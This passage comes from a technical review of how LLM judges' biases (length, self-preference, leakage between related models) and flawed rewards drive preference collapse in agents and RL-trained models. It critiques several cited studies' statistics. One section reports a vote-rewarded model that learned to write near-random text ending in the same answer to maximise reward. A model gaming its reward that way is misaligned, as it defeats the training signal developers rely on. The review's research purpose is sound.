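In the audit, Liu tested for a bias towards longer answers by comparing the lengths of the 60 answers from the wording check with the weights from the GPT-4o run. The six strategies' average lengths and their weights had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. "Step by step" had both the longest answers and the largest weight. But across the 60 single answers, the correlation was 0.219 and not statistically significant (p = 0.093). Liu treats the single answer as the right unit of analysis and concludes that the evidence doesn't support a strong explanation based on format alone.

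The two figures differ because answers that use the same strategy vary in length but share one weight. The "step by step" answers, for example, ranged from 45 to 2,509 characters, and all of them enter the calculation with a weight of 48.4%. Averaging by strategy removes this variation. For ordinary correlations, the single-answer figure equals the strategy-level figure multiplied by the square root of the share of length variation that lies between strategies. Rank correlations follow this rule only roughly, but 0.219 and 0.89 would put that share at about 6%. An answer's length therefore depends very little on its strategy, even though the strategies' average lengths correlate strongly with their weights.

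The judge could still cause collapse despite the low figure, because a small average difference between strategies is enough. Over many rounds, the random variation within each strategy averages out, but this difference remains.

The high correlation is also weak evidence. With six strategies, random rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 3% of the time. The weights also come from the single run in which "step by step" probably gained most of its weight by beating itself. And if the judge was given only the first 300 characters of each answer, it couldn't have distinguished an answer of 600 characters from one of 2,500. A better test would check whether the longer answer in each pair tended to win, which would require the raw verdicts.

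### How a judge's verdicts made a model too brief

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, traced a length bias from a judge's verdicts into a trained model. Qian wanted to make a small Chinese-language model sound less like an AI, with fewer stock phrases such as "not … but rather" and fewer repetitive passages. Adding information about pronunciation and speech rhythm to the training didn't help, so Qian used GLM-5.3-Flash as a judge. The judge first had to pass a test on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got all of them right.

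The small model (0.6 billion parameters) wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts that asked for about 300 characters. From these Qian formed 382 pairs of answers to the same prompt, leaving out pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 characters. Two separate copies of the judge compared each pair, one in each order, and agreed on 307 pairs. Keeping only those pairs filters out most position errors, but not a preference that both copies share. The shorter answer won in 68% of the agreed pairs.

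Qian then used the agreed pairs for DPO. After a first run on 89 pairs, the median answer length fell from 237 characters to 151. The results otherwise looked good. On prompts held back from training, the judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's 83% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and the repetition had disappeared.

A second run, from the same starting model but with 240 pairs, reduced the median answer length to 75 characters, a quarter of what the prompts asked for. DPO had shortened the median by 162 characters, although the two answers in a training pair never differed by more than 100.

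Qian tried to remove the bias from the data. Balancing the lengths across the whole dataset didn't help, because DPO learns from the difference within each pair. Using only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters still left the answers too short. Qian's explanation is that the colloquial style the judge preferred tends to be brief anyway.

Adding an imitation term to the training objective worked better. Qian minimised

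$$L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

where $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the usual DPO loss, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $|y_w|$ is its length and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. DPO by itself depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so it can reduce its loss even while both become less likely and the model drifts towards text that resembles neither. The imitation term counts against the model whenever the winning answers themselves become unlikely, and those answers were of ordinary length.

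With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the answers grew longer again but lost much of the new style. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, they kept the new style, and the judge preferred them to the original model's answers 77% of the time. Qian gives the median length as 213 characters in the text but 156 in a table, so it is unclear how far the length recovered. If the lower figure is right, the answers were barely longer than after the first run.

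The judge may have favoured shorter text because it was less repetitive, not because it was short. Repetition makes text both longer and worse, and it was the fault the judge mentioned most often. Each verdict could therefore have been reasonable while the pairs as a whole taught the model to be brief. An agent that picks strategies could likewise learn to favour one that keeps winning because of something that tends to accompany it.

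This small study used one judge, one kind of short essay and eight held-out prompts. Unlike most judges, its judge favoured shorter answers. In their review of earlier work, Yang and colleagues describe a persistent bias towards longer ones. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of a length bias for their own judge and task.

### Biases that pass through memory

Some agents store past answers and consult them on later tasks, so a judge's bias could continue to affect answers after the judge is no longer used. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested this with two artificial biases, one towards longer answers and one towards phrases that appeal to authority, such as "studies show". A first agent wrote four answers to each task, and a biased evaluator picked the one to store. A second agent then used the stored answers on new tasks. Liu compared its answers with those of an agent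 that used answers picked by an unbiased evaluator.

The preference for length persisted in one model, DeepSeek V4-Chat, where the distance between the two agents averaged 13.18 over three runs. Having a language model summarise the memories reduced the distance to 2.03. In two stronger models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was zero, though Liu ran the Claude test only once. The preference for authority didn't persist in any of 15 controlled runs. The distance of 11.45 for authority that still appears in the abstract came from a single earlier run that Liu couldn't replicate.

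The size of the length effect is unclear because Liu defines the distance in terms of evaluator scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be 13 apart. If the unit is really words, the change is small for answers of about 300 words.

The zeros are also suspicious, as in the coupling test, because two agents with different memories would normally write at least slightly different answers. For authority, Liu mentions that in some runs the candidate answers all scored about the same, however many of the phrases they contained. The biased evaluator may then have stored much the same answers as the unbiased one, leaving little bias to pass on. If so, the test didn't really measure whether a preference for authority persists. Only the preference for length has evidence of persisting, and only in one model.

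### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model's favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or by people. It distinguishes this from self-recognition, the ability to tell which texts are its own. A model can prefer its own outputs without recognising them, for instance if it favours the style in which it writes.

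Self-preference in the strict sense can't make Liu's agent favour one strategy, because the same executor writes both answers in every comparison. The judge wrote both answers in self-evaluation and neither otherwise. Self-preference could matter for an agent that chooses which of several models should do a task, because the answers would then come from different models.

When one model writes everything, the greater danger is a bias towards familiar text. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that a broader definition of self-preference covers outputs similar to the judge's own. If a judge had this bias, a strategy that produces the sort of answer the judge would write would have a consistent advantage over one that produces something unusual.

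A model that picks its own answer may be right to do so. To separate justified choices from bias, Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where a mechanical check can establish which answer is correct. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, presenting each pair in both orders. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 97% of the cases where it picked its own, which Chen and colleagues call legitimate self-preference. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time, which they call harmful. Both figures are possible because when only one answer is right, it is usually the strong model's.

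Even the 86% needn't reflect a judge's preference for its own work. A model that gets a problem wrong is also likely to misjudge wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge still voted for it. They measured the probability of each vote, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 86%. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6%, about 5 points less than it gave other models'.

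Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to 37,448 comparisons from reruns of four earlier studies. About half of the reported effects (51%) remained statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. Some models do favour their own answers, but most of the self-preference measured in those studies was ordinary misjudgement.

Misjudgement can still harm training. If a judge accepts a certain kind of mistake as correct, strategies that often lead to that mistake will win more than they should, no matter who wrote the answer.

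For everyday questions without a right answer, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers out of ten, and treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer over an equally good one in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked the designated answer in pairs by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral.

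Subtracting the baseline does not seem to remove a judge's general taste for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Suppose a judge always prefers lists. When it compares answers from two other models, the designated answer is as likely to be the one with the list as the one without, so the judge picks it half the time, just as a consistent judge with no taste for lists would. If the judge also writes lists, it will pick its own answers more than half the time, and the difference will count as self-preference. The subtraction mainly corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers.

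That may matter little for predicting collapse, because a judge's preference for its own style would itself favour one strategy over another. But a score near zero doesn't make a model a good judge. Llama-3.2-3B had one of the most neutral scores because its verdicts depended on position and hardly on content.

The definition of equal quality depends on two other models, which may also be biased. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers, mostly close cases, by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method's for 79.8% of pairs.

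Self-preference might also make a model reluctant to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this on drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as "write everything in capitals". A program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the fault without breaking any other instruction, and then either the model that had written the draft or a different one decided whether to accept it. Models rejected 15.3% of these valid corrections when the draft was their own and 20.4% when it was another model's, so there was no sign that self-preference made them reluctant.

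The comparison covered only 85 drafts and four mid-tier models, and Guey and Bougault can't rule out an effect smaller than about 13 points. The other models' rejection rates also ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A rule about capitals leaves little room for taste, so we can't infer much from the result about how a model would treat edits to a letter or a story.

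### Preference leakage between related models

A judge may also favour a model trained on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the large models judge these "students" against each other.

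Their preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that the two judges gave that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6%, which corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. The score fell as the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training text became more distant:

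| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

However, GPT-4o and Llama scored almost exactly zero when paired with each other, although both showed clear leakage when paired with Gemini. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. The score detects only disagreement between two judges, so a bias they share wouldn't show up.

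When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But the answers did differ in recognisable ways, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Style and format seem to account for much of the bias. In a later test with a newer Gemini model as judge, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the format instead reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

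In loops that train an agent on verdicts, the judge usually compares answers rather than writing examples to imitate. Li and colleagues also tested this setup by training students with DPO on the large models' verdicts, and the score was only 5.2%. They ran a single round of training, so they didn't measure how much leakage would build up over many.

Leakage also makes it harder to notice that an agent has collapsed. If a developer trains an agent with one OpenAI model as judge and then uses another to check the result, the second model may have the same bias and favour the same style. The problem is likely to be worse for writing than for arithmetic, since Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions.

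### When a judge can't tell which answer is better

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better has to guess or go by something other than quality. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often this happens with proposals for AI safety research, which can't be checked mechanically. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

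Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that other researchers' scores would give the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked that winner 60% of the time. Almost all the other models were within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

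Suppose one of an agent's strategies always produced proposals that experts clearly preferred to the baseline's. With a judge as accurate as Fable 5, that strategy would win 60% of its comparisons, but chance could easily hide this lead over 30 rounds. With a judge that guessed, it would win only about half.

Fable 5's errors may not come from guessing, though. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A judge that guessed would do that badly less than 2% of the time if the pairs were independent, but they aren't entirely, because some proposals appear in several pairs. They found some evidence that the cause is models focusing too much on how closely a proposal answers the question it was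 given. A judge with that bias would keep rewarding whichever strategy stays closest to the question, even when experts preferred a proposal that departed from it.

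## How much is the judge's bias and how much is real merit

To separate bias from merit, Liu replaced the judge with a check of whether each answer was correct. The agent then reached a PCI of 0.251, compared with 1.464 when GPT-4o was the judge. Liu's argument has five steps:

1. An agent that learns only from correctness concentrates its weights as much as the strategies' merit warrants.
2. That agent reaches a PCI of 0.251.
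3. The same agent reaches 1.464 when GPT-4o judges it.
4. Only the source of the verdicts differs between the two.
5. The gap therefore measures the judge's bias.

Steps 1 and 4 are wrong, and the figure in step 2 is hard to reconcile with Liu's own description of the experiment.

### Most correct answers tie

Under the correctness check, the drawn strategy wins if its answer is right and the baseline's is wrong. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the round is a tie and the weights don't change. GPT-4o has to choose A or B, so nearly all of its 16 verdicts change the weights. The two agents therefore probably had very different numbers of updates over the same number of rounds.

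In a later test by Liu, DeepSeek-chat's answers were right 93.1% of the time. If the errors in two such answers were independent, exactly one answer would be right in 12.8% of comparisons, or about two rounds in 16. The real share is probably lower, because a model tends to fail on the same questions whatever instruction it is given.

An agent can't learn much from two updates. Under the additive rule in *EPC*, a single win from equal weights gives a PCI of 0.234, and five losses by five different strategies give 0.249. Two updates decided by coin flips give a root-mean-square PCI of 0.27. The reported 0.251 is therefore about what the agent would reach if it had learned nothing about the strategies from correctness.

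Liu adds that the visual tasks had no checkable answers, so coin flips decided them. This makes the low PCI of 0.251 harder to explain. If half of the 16 rounds were visual, eight coin-flip updates alone would produce a root-mean-square PCI of 0.53, and a single run would rarely end as low as 0.251. The figure may describe only the text rounds, or Liu may have averaged the weights of several runs before calculating the PCI. Chance favourites partly cancel when runs are averaged, and four or five runs would be enough to bring 0.53 down to about 0.25. Liu doesn't give the number of runs, and the audit lists the same figure as a "mixed reference".

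Liu also calls 0.251 a lower bound and says any PCI above it "contains a bias component". But Liu's coin-flip judge averaged 0.716, so random choices would count as biased by that standard.

Even an accurate figure would apply only to one set of tasks and one number of rounds. For example, the agent that does long multiplication has one method that is right 98% of the time and others, including the baseline, that are right 70% of the time. With a correctness reward, the reliable method's share rises on average from 9% to only 11% in 16 rounds. It reaches 90% after about 310 rounds, when the PCI is about 2.8. That PCI is nearly twice the GPT-4o figure, and all of it is due to the method's greater accuracy.

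### The calibration test

In the audit, Liu also compared preference with merit in a second way, by having DeepSeek-chat judge its own answers in ten runs of 16 rounds and comparing each strategy's win rate with its accuracy on 20 tasks with known answers. Liu used expected calibration error, which groups strategies with similar win rates and averages the gaps between each group's average win rate and average accuracy. Liu concludes from the result, 0.308, that the judge's preferences are "substantially miscalibrated".

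A win rate measures how often a strategy beats the baseline, while accuracy measures how often its answers are right, so the two shouldn't be expected to match. Suppose every strategy is right 93.1% of the time and the judge is perfectly fair. Each strategy then beats the baseline in half of its comparisons, and the calibration error is 0.431, which is worse than the reported 0.308. For the error to be zero, the judge would have to prefer every strategy to the baseline 93.1% of the time, even when that strategy is the baseline itself.

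The small number of comparisons further increases the error. Sixteen rounds give each of the eleven strategies fewer than 1.5 comparisons on average, so many win rates are bound to be 0% or 100%. With one comparison per strategy, a coin-flip judge would have a calibration error of 0.50, because the winners would be off by 0.069 and the losers by 0.931.

An error below 0.431 suggests that the drawn strategies won more than half the time. If the calculation gave each strategy equal weight, their average win rate was at least 62%. The judge could produce this result by favouring the first answer, since the printed prompt always puts the drawn strategy first.

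Liu also found almost no correlation between preference and accuracy (−0.038). But the strategies may have been equally accurate. Liu reports a spread of 0.056 around the average of 0.931, and chance alone would produce a spread of 0.057 in scores on 20 tasks. In the audit's limitations section, Liu reports not having yet applied the calibration measures to a held-out benchmark with known answers, which contradicts the audit's description of the test.

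### A fairer comparison

A researcher can find out which strategies a judge favours without training an agent, because the average path of the weights depends only on the strategies' win rates, which the researcher can measure directly. Comparing each of the other ten strategies with the baseline on 400 tasks would take about 8,400 model calls and cost about 12 dollars at the rate Liu paid for self-evaluation. Each win rate would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The researcher should hide the strategies' names and randomise the order of the answers.

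If the tasks have known answers, the researcher can sort the pairs by correctness. When only one answer is right, the verdicts show how often the judge picks it and whether the judge's mistakes favour a particular strategy. When both are right, a consistent preference must come from something other than correctness. It could be a bias towards lists or a sensible preference for clearer explanations, so people would have to read a sample of those pairs to tell which.

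The tasks need to be harder than Liu's. At 93.1% accuracy, only about 51 of 400 pairs would contain exactly one right answer, compared with 168 at 70%. It would also help to include strategies whose merits are known in advance, such as one that is clearly more accurate and one that numbers its lines but does no extra work. A fair judge would favour the first and ignore the numbering.

Training runs are still useful for measuring how far an agent deviates from its average path by chance. Each condition should have the same number of updates, not rounds, and its own coin-flip control. Thirty runs per condition would reduce the standard error of the average PCI to about 0.04. The PCI doesn't identify which strategy is the favourite, so the main result should be each strategy's average weight under the judge minus its average weight under the correctness reward.

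### Why merit needs fresh tasks

An agent's record of wins is poor evidence of its favourite's merit, because the favourite rose by winning those comparisons. This is true even when the scoring has no errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions with known answers. Hu and Tang also scored the final instruction on 600 questions that the loop never used.

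In a preregistered study, the score that guided selection exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set used for selection had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6.

The cause is that the loop selects lucky scores. If an instruction is right 70% of the time, its score on a 16-question test has a standard deviation of 11.5 points. If four such instructions had independent errors, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average. In Hu and Tang's loop, all the candidates answered the same questions, so their errors were partly shared, which would tend to reduce this inflation. But the loop also reused those questions for many generations, which would tend to increase it.

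After the first rewrite, most proposed changes made the instruction worse, and only 4% to 39% improved it, depending on the model and task. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't reliably improve the final result. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average exaggeration of the gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points.

Liu's agent can make the same error. A strategy that leads after 16 rounds has usually won more often than its true win rate would predict, so its weight and its record both overstate its merit.

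### Correct rewards narrow models too

Studies that update a model's parameters give better evidence of what a correct reward does over time. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model typically writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

This can favour one right method over another. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 50% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods always work. In the simplest version of this training, the model has a separate score for each option, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and each score changes in proportion to

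$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the option's probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Both methods earn 1, but A's score at first rises five times as fast because the model uses A five times as often. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the model uses A 96% of the time and B only 3%. If training had removed failures without changing the balance between the methods, the shares would be 82.5% and 16.5%.

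Liu's multiplicative rule, as printed, also favours whichever strategy is already common. The exact figures won't carry over to a real network, where the methods share parameters. But the example shows that even a correct reward can cause preference collapse, since A has no more merit than B.

Experiments have found a similar narrowing. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, as recounted in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026). The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that this loss can occur only on problems the original model sometimes solved. It sorts problems by how often the original model solves them to show where the loss occurs.

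Right answers can become rarer without disappearing completely. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studied models that had spent different amounts of time imitating example answers before GRPO. In the model that had imitated for longest, entropy fell by 62% and the success rate over ten attempts collapsed between steps 50 and 200 of GRPO. The paper attributes the lower success rate to right answers becoming rarer, because the range of problems the model could solve shrank much less.

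A fall in entropy doesn't by itself show that a model has lost anything useful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) says that the model may have lost mistakes, redundant wording, or useful ways of reaching a right answer. Only losing the last of these is harmful. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models could keep improving without losing entropy, and that the relationship between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting success over many attempts as well as success on one.

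Researchers can also change the objective so that it rewards exploration. One way is to reward a group of answers for containing at least one right answer. For $N$ answers, of which $N_{\text{wrong}}$ are wrong, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the average reward for groups of $k$ as

$$\bar R = 1 - \binom{N_{\text{wrong}}}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With eight answers and groups of four, two right answers give a reward of 0.79. Six right answers give the full reward of 1, because every group of four then contains a right one. At that point training stops favouring right answers over wrong ones. Ordinary training would continue to favour the six right answers, which mostly use A in the example of methods A and B. The marks are equally accurate under both kinds of training, so any difference in narrowing comes from the objective.

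### A correct reward that went wrong

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, reports a more dramatic failure. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems using REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for code that passed its tests and 0 otherwise. The success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Lin did this long run only once, but found the same rise and fall in shorter stages of training, over several repetitions and with a smaller model.

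A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. In one test with three consecutive stages of 50 steps, the success rates at the end of each stage were 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and 7%, 10% and 8% with one. GRPO gave a better final average after ten stages of 20 steps (20.7% against 11.8%), but with either method, the success rate ended a stage about 17 percentage points below its peak.

Part of that gap could be a winner's curse. If single readings have a standard deviation of 9 points, the highest of 20 will be about 17 points above the average even when nothing declines. Lin's readings do seem to vary a lot. Lin resumed training for 20 steps from each of two saved versions. The success rate ended at 81% from the step 50 version and at zero from the supposedly collapsed step 150 version, but the averages over those 20 steps were 27% and 24%, and the collapsed version's first reading was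 41%. Noise explains the long run less convincingly if its readings stayed near zero.

A biased judge can't explain a fall in the score that training was meant to raise. The fall isn't clearly preference collapse either, since a model that settled on one working method would keep its score. Lin suggests that the model came to rely on a few brittle patterns, but the main experiments measured only the success rate, not the variety of solutions.

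### True answers against a model's own votes

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a flawed reward is to train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one according to the true answers and the other according to its own judgements. Several groups have done this with the majority-vote reward from TTRL, which treats the model's most common answer as correct. That reward ignores layout, so these experiments test the effect of reinforcing a model's own most common answers, not the effect of a judge's preference for a style.

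Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using either votes among the model's own answers or the true answers. They took 32 answers to each problem. On two of the sets, training on votes matched the peak performance of training on true answers, measured on separate competition problems. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, both models improved together at first. The vote-trained model then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and got worse, while the other kept improving. At its best, the vote-trained model reached 75% of the other's final performance.

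The vote-based reward jumped just as real accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earned the maximum reward because every answer agreed with the majority. Because the text before the answer was so random, a developer who watched only for falling entropy would have missed the collapse.

When Shafayat and colleagues collected the votes once from the original model and kept them fixed, training stayed stable, and the model performed about as well as it had at its best with changing votes. The fixed votes also contained mistakes, but the model couldn't change them by changing its answers. This suggests that the collapse came more from feedback between the model's answers and the votes used to mark them than from the initial errors.

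Even before any collapse, the two rewards have different effects on a model. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward, on the same problems in the same order. They tested both resulting models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and recorded the accuracy of single answers and of the most common answer among 64. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used a simpler method, in which a model is trained to imitate its own answers that match the target.

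| Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points | True answers | Own votes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, single answer | 26.2 | 23.7 |
| Wilson and colleagues, most common of 64 answers | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 5.5 | 1.5 |

In the first experiment, votes did nearly as well as true answers on single attempts, mostly because the model became more likely to give the answer it already favoured. True answers were much better at changing which answer the model favoured. In the *Jury* experiment, a vote among other models raised the score by 4.5 points, close to the gain from true answers. The paper's explanation is that other models don't share all of the trained model's mistakes.

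Prolonged training on votes tends to harm performance. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in an idealised version of this training, the reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1 even if that answer is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on a model's votes with rewards based on its confidence, and performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics remained stable when trained on votes, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own confidence.

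The main exception is training on a small set of problems, where He and colleagues found no collapse even when the model's initial favourite answers were all wrong. Similarly, Shafayat and colleagues found that a model trained on 30 competition problems became nearly unanimous on each one while its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model has little left to learn once its answers agree, whereas a large set keeps providing new problems on which it can earn more reward by making its answers more uniform.

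### Which mistakes change what a model learns

The number of wrong marks turns out to matter less than whether they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues measured the direction in which one update would move a model's parameters under different rewards, then compared it with the direction under true answers. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means that the update points partly the opposite way. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the results included:

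| Source of the marks | Wrong marks | Agreement with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| True answers with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| True answers with errors that depend on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True answers with errors that depend on length | 31% | −0.13 |
| The model's own majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A trained reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |

The value of 1.01 reflects sampling error. Wilson and colleagues created the length-dependent errors by marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. Random errors largely cancel because they push the model in different directions on different problems, while a rule about length pushes it the same way on every problem.

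Random errors still slow learning. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the marks is flipped at random, the average update is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. The same factor applies in Liu's loop. Reversing 30% of a judge's verdicts at random would cut a strategy's 10-point lead over an even split to 4 points, but the strategy would stay ahead on average. A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether the judge will cause collapse.

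The reward model's value of 0.98 is reassuring for a single update, at least in mathematics. But the small deviation has a consistent direction, so it grows in proportion to the number of updates, whereas independent random errors grow only with the square root of that number. Wilson and colleagues found that the majority vote's errors fell in between. Over nine training steps, these errors accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would, although each update on its own was almost indistinguishable from one based on true answers.

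## What happens when the model's parameters are retrained each round

When developers retrain a model on a judge's verdicts, a small but consistent preference can grow from one round to the next. How much it grows depends mainly on the reference model, which the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to. Further rounds add little if the reference stays fixed, but if each round's model becomes the next reference, even a slight preference can eventually dominate the model's outputs.

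### What a single round aims for

Xiao and colleagues start from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which is also the basis of DPO. The trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For two answers A and B, this means

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

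In the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ is the odds that A beats B. When β is 1, training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the judge's odds. Suppose the reference model writes numbered lists and paragraphs equally often, and the judge prefers lists 55% of the time. The trained model then also writes lists 55% of the time.

The match depends on the reference model having no preference between the answers. In Xiao and colleagues' example, 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the reward model is perfect. If the reference model picks apples 79% of the time, the trained model picks them 90% of the time. If the reference model picks apples only 10% of the time, the trained model picks them 21% of the time, so it still usually picks oranges. At a reference probability of 1%, training raises apples only to 2.3%, and at zero it has no effect. Xiao and colleagues also show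 that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the problem.

A smaller β reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the preference. With β at 0.1, the 55-to-45 preference for lists produces a model that writes lists 88% of the time. In the apples example, the model that started at 10% ends at 99.8%.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by drawing two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities, using Meta's Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may be responsible, because a text's probability is a product with one factor per token.

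That comparison doesn't show that a model rarely gives one kind of answer. Suppose a model writes 100-token and 120-token answers equally often and gives each token a probability of about a half. Any particular 100-token answer is then about a million times as probable as any particular 120-token answer, because there are about a million times as many 120-token answers. How often a model uses a format or expresses a viewpoint depends on the total probability of all the answers that share it. The formula also applies to those totals, provided the answers within each group earn equal rewards.

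### Repeating the round

A second round with the same reference model and the same judge has the same solution as the first, so lists stay at 55% however many rounds developers run.

In practice the reference often changes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the usual form of iterative DPO, in which each round's model becomes the reference for the next, and warns that errors may grow as a result. The formula shows how. Each round multiplies the odds by 55/45 again, so after $t$ rounds with β at 1 they are

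$$\left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{t}$$

The share of lists is 60% after two rounds, 73% after five, 88% after ten and 98% after 20. These percentages come from applying the formula repeatedly and don't appear in the papers. They hold only if every round reaches the exact solution and the judge's preference stays at 55 to 45. Real training often stops short of the solution, which would slow the growth.

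The KL penalty does little to prevent this because each step is small. No round has a KL divergence much above 0.005, and the divergences for all 20 rounds add up to about 0.05. The divergence between the final model and the original is 0.60, but no round's objective includes it.

In the example of the agent with five ways of answering, numbered steps would make up more than half of all answers after about seven rounds of retraining and 90% after about 18. With the same preference, Liu's additive rule takes about 240 and 620 rounds to reach those shares. Each round of retraining changes the agent more because it uses a whole batch of verdicts instead of one.

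For the same reason, chance matters much less. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 pairs by coin flip in each round, and every pair contains one list and one paragraph. After 20 rounds with β at 1, the share of lists would typically be about 7 points from 50%, compared with 48 points for the steady 55-to-45 preference. So a strong concentration on one format in a retrained model is more likely to reflect a consistent preference or the training objective than luck.

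### The same growth without a penalty or losing answers

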